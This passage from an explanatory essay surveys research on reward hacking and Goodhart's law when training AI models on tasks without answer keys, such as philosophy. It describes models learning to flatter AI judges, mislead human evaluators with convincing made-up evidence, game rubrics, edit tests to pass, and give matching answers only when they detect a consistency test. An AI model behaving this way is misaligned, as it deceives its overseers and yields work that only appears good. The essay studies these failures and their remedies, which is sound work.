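and suppose that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of answers that score *s*:

average quality = *s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

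If the two variances are equal, this is *s*/2. An answer that scores four points above average is then two points better than average, and error accounts for the other two. For the same reason, students who come top in an exam usually do a little worse when they resit it.

This isn't a serious problem by itself, since answers with higher scores are still better on average. Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that quality and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 answers happens to contain a trick, such as flattering the judge, that adds ten points to the score whatever the answer's quality. If developers always choose the answer with the highest score, its average quality will be:

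| Answers to choose from | Without the trick | With the trick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

When answers can contain the trick, choosing from 1,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 100. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 contains the trick, and if so, an answer with the trick will almost certainly win. Among 10,000 answers, about ten contain it, and the highest-scoring of those usually wins.

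Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. If the tail is heavy enough, increasingly strict selection eventually yields answers that are no better on average than unselected ones. Stricter selection keeps improving the answers if the tail is light enough and errors are independent of quality. The two reward models they tested (models that score answers during training) seemed to have light tails, but they think errors and quality probably aren't independent in practice.

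Results like these make Goodhart's law more precise. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent, and gives an example in which large errors tend to go with low quality. In that example, optimizing the measure drives quality towards zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Philosophical arguments may well be like this, since leaving out the best objection can make an argument both worse and more convincing.

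### Learning what the judge accepts

Each time a trick earns a reward in training, the model becomes more likely to use it again. A model that begins by flattering the judge in 1 of 1,000 answers could end up doing it in all of them. Choosing between a model's finished answers doesn't change how often it uses the trick.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) could predict which flaw in an AI judge a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model already produced a type of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. If 2% of answers flatter the judge and the judge accepts half of those, the product is 1%. A subtler trick that always works but appears in only 0.5% of answers has a product of 0.5%, so the model should learn flattery first. In their experiments, models exploited the judge only on hard problems, where they seldom earned a reward by solving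 the problem.

Developers could make the same calculation before training a model on philosophy. They could count how often it flatters the judge or praises its own answer, but they wouldn't know to count answers based on a false moral premise.

People who judge answers can be exploited too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. They used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known answers. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a story or ten minutes to judge a program.

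| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward based on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a reward based on what chatbot users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, but it removed some of the signs that people relied on to spot mistakes. Before training, a model with a wrong answer sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, so people could see that something had gone wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed the tests that people wrote for them.

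The danger may be smaller than these figures suggest. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions weren't given the stories. The model in training was given only the beginning of each story, which wasn't enough to answer roughly 87% of the questions. They reran one of the three settings with whole stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers.

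The flawed setup may be closer to philosophy than the corrected one, because nobody who judges an argument about the repugnant conclusion has a text that contains the answer. When the judge can read the story, a model can earn a high score by answering correctly. Without such a text, it may be easier for a model to score well by sounding right. This isn't certain, though. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model only the shortened stories, it learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose.

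### Rewards for tasks without an answer key

Since then, developers have looked for other ways to train models on tasks that nobody can mark automatically. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) describes three kinds of reward: scores from a separate model, the model's own certainty about its answers, and rubrics. It notes that researchers had tested certainty rewards only on tasks with short answers or automatic checks, so we can infer little from those tests about how well such rewards would work for philosophical essays.

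A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects", that an AI judge marks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an older, fairly small model on medical and science questions. They checked the results with three leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

With a weak judge, the model learned to get credit it didn't deserve. Early in the medical training, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria the model had newly been credited with meeting, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Better judges therefore help a great deal, which is encouraging because AI judges are improving.

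But a strong judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the three leading models used the rubrics to compare medical answers, they chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding mistakes or other faults. Training made the answers longer and more complete, but less accurate.

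*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the ways models exploit judges that score with rubrics. A rubric for a philosophical question might give points for stating the repugnant conclusion, describing critical-level theories and answering an objection. A model could do all this without weighing any of it well. Whoever writes the rubric could add the criterion "gives the repugnant conclusion the right weight", but would then have to decide what that weight is.

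### How a model could pass each check

A good record on answerable questions is hard to fake, because a model has to get the answers right. But developers may reward correct answers where they have an answer key and answers that please a judge where they don't. A model could then learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, reasoning carefully about physics and writing whatever the judge likes about ethics. Its excellent record on answerable questions would give people almost no reason to trust its answers about ethics.

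Proof checkers are also hard to fool, but a model rewarded for every valid proof of totalism can choose premises that already contain most of the conclusion. In ordinary prose, it can clearly explain the steps that readers are likely to check while passing quickly over the others.

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, as the attempts to force consistency on forecasters showed. It could apply one simple theory to everything, or learn to recognize when a tester is asking two versions of the same question and give matching answers only then.

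Researchers have already trained models by having them answer the same question many times and rewarding the answers that match the majority. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this pushes a model towards whichever answer it already gave most often, whether or not that answer is right. For example, a model that favours totalism in 60% of its answers before training would end up favouring it in nearly all of them. Someone who asked it ten times would then get the same answer every time instead of a six-to-four split, even though the model had learned nothing about population ethics.

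In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement rose faster under this kind of training than when researchers used the real answers as rewards, but accuracy didn't improve to match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model learned to answer "0" to science problems regardless of the question. In two examples, its reasoning reached the correct result (68.4 grams of sugar in one), but its final answer was still 0. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, reports that training on majority votes can help at first and then collapse.

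Repeated answers can also agree more without any such reward. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched models' reasoning on and off and changed nothing else about the models. In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers were more likely to match each other when it reasoned.

Agreement between separately trained models is harder to produce through training, because one developer's training doesn't directly change another developer's model. But if several developers reward answers that match those of other leading models, they will create the agreement that people want to use as evidence.

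Human approval after reflection is harder to use as a reward because it takes so long to collect. Hindsight ratings improved the shopping chatbot's advice, but a model rewarded when people approve of its moral advice a year later could also do well by changing what people value, or by recommending choices that people rarely regret, whether or not those choices are right.

### Keeping some checks out of training

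An obvious remedy is to reserve some checks for testing and never reward a model for passing them. The DeepMind researchers tested their model on something other than the quality of its arguments, which is how they discovered that it still sided with the narrator. Mahmoud and colleagues noticed the decline in their model's medical answers by asking judges to ignore the rubrics.

But a check can become misleading even if nobody trains on it. The test with reordered options was held out of training in the DeepMind experiment, and the model's score on it improved while its moral judgement didn't. Training had made the model more decisive, and that alone made its verdicts steadier. Held-out checks are most useful when they test for the faults that training is likely to cause. To check a model rewarded for firm verdicts, developers might retell the same dispute from the other person's side or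 include a false assumption in the question.

The benefit also varies between subjects. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents problems on which they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the tests. An AI judge caught the clear cases very well, and held-out tests improved detection very little. A judge can recognize this kind of cheating by reading the code, but it won't notice a false premise in a philosophical argument if it also believes the premise.

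Developers can also vary the checks during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at each step, so that a model can't easily earn its reward by following a template. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add missing ones, such as a penalty for false claims.

Fresh human feedback may help more, because people can respond to the latest ways the model has learned to exploit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate how much better the final model becomes if developers split the same amount of optimization into *k* rounds and collect new feedback for each. Under simplifying assumptions, the benefit is proportional to log *k*, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. But new feedback corrects only the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer. If the people giving feedback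 share a mistaken moral intuition, they will reward that mistake in every round.

### Stopping early

Developers could also limit how hard they optimize. Gao and colleagues let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers by the imitation's score and measured how good the original thought they were. Quality first rose and then fell. When they chose the best of *n* answers, it followed the formula

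quality gain = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the model would normally give, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and beyond that point stricter selection makes the answers worse. So selection alone can go too far, even if nobody retrains the model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the improvement that *M* comparisons between answers can support grows roughly as √log *M*. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. The amount of optimization that developers can safely allow also grows with log *M*. These results assume that, apart from random mistakes, the comparisons reflect what people want to measure.

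Developers need a way to tell when quality has peaked so they can stop training. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had defined the large model's scores as the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no outside judge. They compare how likely a model is to write certain answers with and without being given the rubric. As the model learns the rubric, the difference shrinks. In training with a weak judge, this signal stopped improving at about the same time as the scores from the three leading models, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

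That would have been a good time to stop if the rubric were the only measure. But with a strong judge, the signal kept improving until the end of training, even though the leading models preferred the original model's answers when they judged without the rubrics. The signal shows whether a model is still learning to satisfy the rubric, but not whether the rubric was worth satisfying, which a philosopher would also want to know.

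### Choosing models by a held-out check

Suppose developers train 50 models, give them all a held-out check and release the one with the highest score. They haven't trained any model on the check, but choosing the winner this way still optimizes for it. If each score is the sum of quality and error, and these are independent and normal with equal variances, then on average half of the winner's lead is error. Choosing that model is sensible because it has the highest expected quality. But its score tends to overstate its quality, and developers shouldn't report it as if they had tested only one model.

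The problem is worse if developers keep trying until something passes. Imagine that all 50 models rely on the same false moral premise and that the check catches each of them 95% of the time, independently. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If a model had to pass a second, independent check that was just as good, this chance would fall to about 12%. Developers could therefore use one held-out check to choose a model and save another to test that model once.

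One round of selection does much less damage to a check than training on it would. Picking one model out of 50 can pass on at most log₂ 50 (about 5.6) bits of information about the check, whereas the DeepMind training used about 43,000 comparisons in each pass through the dilemmas. But the information adds up over repeated rounds. If developers chose one model out of 50 in each of 20 generations, using the same check every time, they could pass on up to 113 bits. This is enough to store the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions, so a short list of philosophical test cases might not remain a useful check for many rungs of the escalating ladder.

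New test cases would slow this down, and philosophers could write them faster than developers could use them up. But the philosophers would still have to decide which answers count as right. If they all accepted the same false premise, a model whose answers relied on it would pass every new test, and developers would keep choosing such models even if none of them passed by luck or trickery.
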